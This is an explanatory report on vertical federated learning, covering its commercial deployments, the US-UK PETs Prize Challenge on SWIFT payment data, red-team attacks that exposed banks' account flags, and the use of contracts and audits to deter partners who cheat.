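Surveys differ on how widely companies use feature-partitioned learning. In 2022, Liu and colleagues, three of whom worked at the Chinese online bank WeBank, described rapid growth in real-world applications. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik found few applications in their review. In 2025, Wu and colleagues, who also include a WeBank researcher, wrote that very few systems had been deployed and that the algorithms weren't ready for widespread use. These views are compatible if a few large companies account for most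 of the activity.

*Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) names four such companies, all Chinese:

- WeBank and its partners built joint models with invoice data.
- Ant Group, a payments company, announced a credit-risk system that uses secure multi-party computation, a way to calculate a joint result while each party's data stays hidden.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a tree algorithm in its Fedlearner software to improve advertising.
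- Tencent used boosted trees to connect advertisers' data with that of advertising platforms.

*A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* also describes an open-source recommendation system that improved performance in a real application. These short accounts confirm that companies have used the technology but give little information about its scale or security. The 2025 survey covers only tree models, so it can't show whether trees are more common than neural networks. Still, the attack experiments mostly tested neural networks, so they provide little evidence about some of the best-known commercial uses.

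The available protections differ between software packages. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik compared seven packages in a table adapted from a 2022 benchmark. They list FATE, an open-source platform that began at WeBank, as supporting regression, neural networks and trees, with complete privacy for both model parameters and gradients. They list Fedlearner as having complete privacy for neither, and its documentation as incomplete. Both packages may have changed since then. A company can also leave an available protection switched off, so the table doesn't show which protections are active in a given deployment.

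Wu and colleagues agree with Pang and colleagues that two-party federations are the most common in practice, but both groups rely on earlier papers rather than a survey of companies. Pang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues disagree about whether passive parties receive the predictions, and the short accounts of commercial systems don't settle the question.

*FedAds* (Wei, Dou and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for predicting whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will then take an action such as buying the product. It uses records from Alibaba's advertising platform and tests both prediction and privacy. These records are much closer to commercial use than photos cut in half, but they come from one company's platform, so they can't show how separate companies would behave towards each other.

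Speed is a particular problem in advertising because systems must choose an advertisement almost immediately. In *Vertical Semi-Federated Learning for Efficient Online Advertising*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2022) consider real-time joint prediction a major obstacle to using vertical federated learning in advertising. Their team included researchers from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. They propose training the model jointly but letting the active party make predictions alone, using a model that has learned to imitate the effect of the missing features.

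Li and colleagues designed this for efficiency, but it would also change the security problem. A partner that isn't involved in predictions can't send a false embedding for one customer, and the active party can drop the partner without losing its model. The partner could still corrupt training. The active party also gives up any new information that only the partner has about a customer, which may be a lender's main reason for the partnership.

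### A public trial with payment data

The US-UK challenge is the best-documented public test of a system with split features. Teams could work on pandemic forecasting or on detecting suspicious payments. The two countries offered a combined $1.6 million in prizes, according to *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* by NIST, the US standards agency, which co-sponsored the American part.

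For the payments task, they used synthetic data from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The task description on HeroX divides the data as follows:

| Party | Data |
|---|---|
| SWIFT | Amount, time, currency, names, addresses and accounts for each payment, and a label saying whether the payment is anomalous |
| Banks | Names and addresses of account holders, and a flag for problems such as a frozen account |

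SWIFT was therefore the active party and would receive the finished model's predictions, while the banks were passive parties. The task combined both arrangements, splitting features between SWIFT and the banks and samples among the banks. Since every payment has a sender and a recipient, one row at SWIFT could require records from two banks. The organisers planned to test the systems with one to ten banks.

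The trial's organisers treated the participating organisations as trustworthy but still asked for protection against malicious ones, since an intruder might take over the systems of a bank or cloud provider. They mainly wanted protection against privacy attacks. Teams had to keep the banks' flags secret, but the red teams' job did not include testing whether a bank could plant a backdoor or help a criminal by sending a false flag. The trial therefore provides evidence about leaks but very little about manipulation.

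A team from Visa Research noticed that the flag was the only useful information the banks added, because SWIFT already had the names and addresses. In the team's system, SWIFT calculated two model updates for each payment, one for a normal account and one for an abnormal one. A cryptographic protocol then selected the correct update without revealing the flag, and a separate party added noise. The winning team, from Rutgers University, instead had the banks extract features and encode them privately. SWIFT added the encoded features to its own data and trained the classifier.

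Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven teams completed the payments task and four reached the final. All the top teams used differential privacy, and most also used cryptography. The second-placed team, PPMLHuskies, said it entered partly because so much earlier work covered only data partitioned by sample.

### How the red teams exposed the banks' flags

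Independent red teams then attacked the finalists' systems. They received the original proposals in advance and had full access to the code for two and a half weeks in February 2023. The winning red team, from ETH Zurich, focused on the banks' flags in the payments task and reported attacks that worked on many systems "with near-perfect accuracy".

Two of its members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), wrote in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that they had significantly compromised every system they evaluated. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from giving details. They were surprised by how many systems had flaws caused by designers misunderstanding the requirements or how the parties interacted. Their reports also covered usefulness, because some systems were fairly secure but predicted little better than chance.

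A flag could leak even if the cryptography works perfectly. Suppose SWIFT has the trained model and sees its exact scores. For a certain payment, the model would give a risk of 0.03 if the account were normal and 0.60 if it were frozen. If the system returns 0.60, SWIFT knows that the account is frozen. This is the simplest case of the equation-solving attack of Luo and colleagues, with one hidden feature with two possible values.

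Differential privacy during training wouldn't prevent this, because it limits what the model reveals about the training records, and this flag belongs to a new payment. Adding noise to the score would hide the flag better but would also make suspicious payments harder to identify. Because of the confidentiality agreement, outsiders can't tell whether the ETH team used this method.

The public result also lacks a baseline. If 99% of accounts had a normal flag, always guessing "normal" would be 99% accurate. The systems were prototypes that teams built in under four months, and the attackers could read all the code. The trial shows that skilled teams using strong privacy tools can still leak a partner's data, but not that the feature split caused the leaks, since nobody built the same system with data split only by samples for comparison.

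NIST and its British partner later published a series of articles on the subject, including the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024). *NIST publishes guidance on privacy-preserving federated learning systems*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes NIST's guidance on split features. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of leaks against the performance lost by preventing them, so it doesn't treat the problem as solved.

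### Why few incidents might come to light

Researchers ran the attacks described in the literature as experiments on their own systems. A lack of public reports of attacks on companies would not show that deployed systems are safe, because few systems have been deployed and an attack might stay secret for several reasons.

A lack of publicly reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 companies run feature-partitioned systems and each has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year, for an average of one attack a year. If the active party discovers a tenth of attacks and a fifth of those discoveries become public, the public would hear of one attack every 50 years on average. The chance of no public reports in five years would be about 90%. If attacks were five times as common, it would still be about 61%.

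Detection may well be this poor, because a curious party can follow the protocol exactly and a false embedding may look like an unusual customer or a matching error. A bank that does find a problem may prefer to settle it privately with its partner, and a confidentiality clause may require this.

Federations of phones have a different problem with reporting attacks. With thousands of participants, the server has more chances to see an attack, but it may not know who controls the phone responsible. A bank with a single partner knows whom to suspect, but it may not be able to prove that an attack took place.

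### Contracts between known companies

Companies that train a model on split features often don't compete with each other. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik give the examples of an airline with a car rental agency and a telephone company with a cable television provider. Two banks that split their data by samples are more likely to be rivals, and one might gain by making the other's model worse. A shop that supplies features to a bank has little reason to harm the bank's model in general, though it could still profit from selling loan approvals or exaggerating its contribution.

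The contract the parties negotiate before training could limit the number of matching runs, restrict who sees predictions, ban attempts to infer labels and give an auditor access to the original features. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik suggest that payment schemes should also penalise parties for supplying wrong data. The penalties would need to allow for honest mistakes, or a shop might have to pay for errors in matching customers.

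Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a shop earns $1,000 by falsifying one embedding, and an audit has a 1% chance of finding it. Any penalty above $100,000 then makes cheating unprofitable on average. With the 1 in 10,000 chance from the earlier audit example, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million, which a small partner might be unable to pay.

If people who buy approvals often fail to repay, the bank can improve these odds by first rechecking the embeddings of borrowers who defaulted despite good scores. This could work only if the shop had to keep the original features and the version of the bottom model it used at the time. An auditor would also need independent evidence that the features were true, such as order or payment records.

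Audits based on outcomes still do little to deter some attackers. A shop employee who sells approvals may not care about the company's liability, and an intruder who had taken over its computers would not either. The challenge organisers included compromised banks in their threat model for a similar reason. However, contracts that make the shop pay for the damage can give it a reason to secure its systems.

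Penalties are less useful against a partner that only wants to learn private data. If a shop can infer the bank's labels without leaving a trace, its chance of being caught is close to zero, and even a very large fine may not deter it. The bank would do better to limit what the gradients and predictions reveal.
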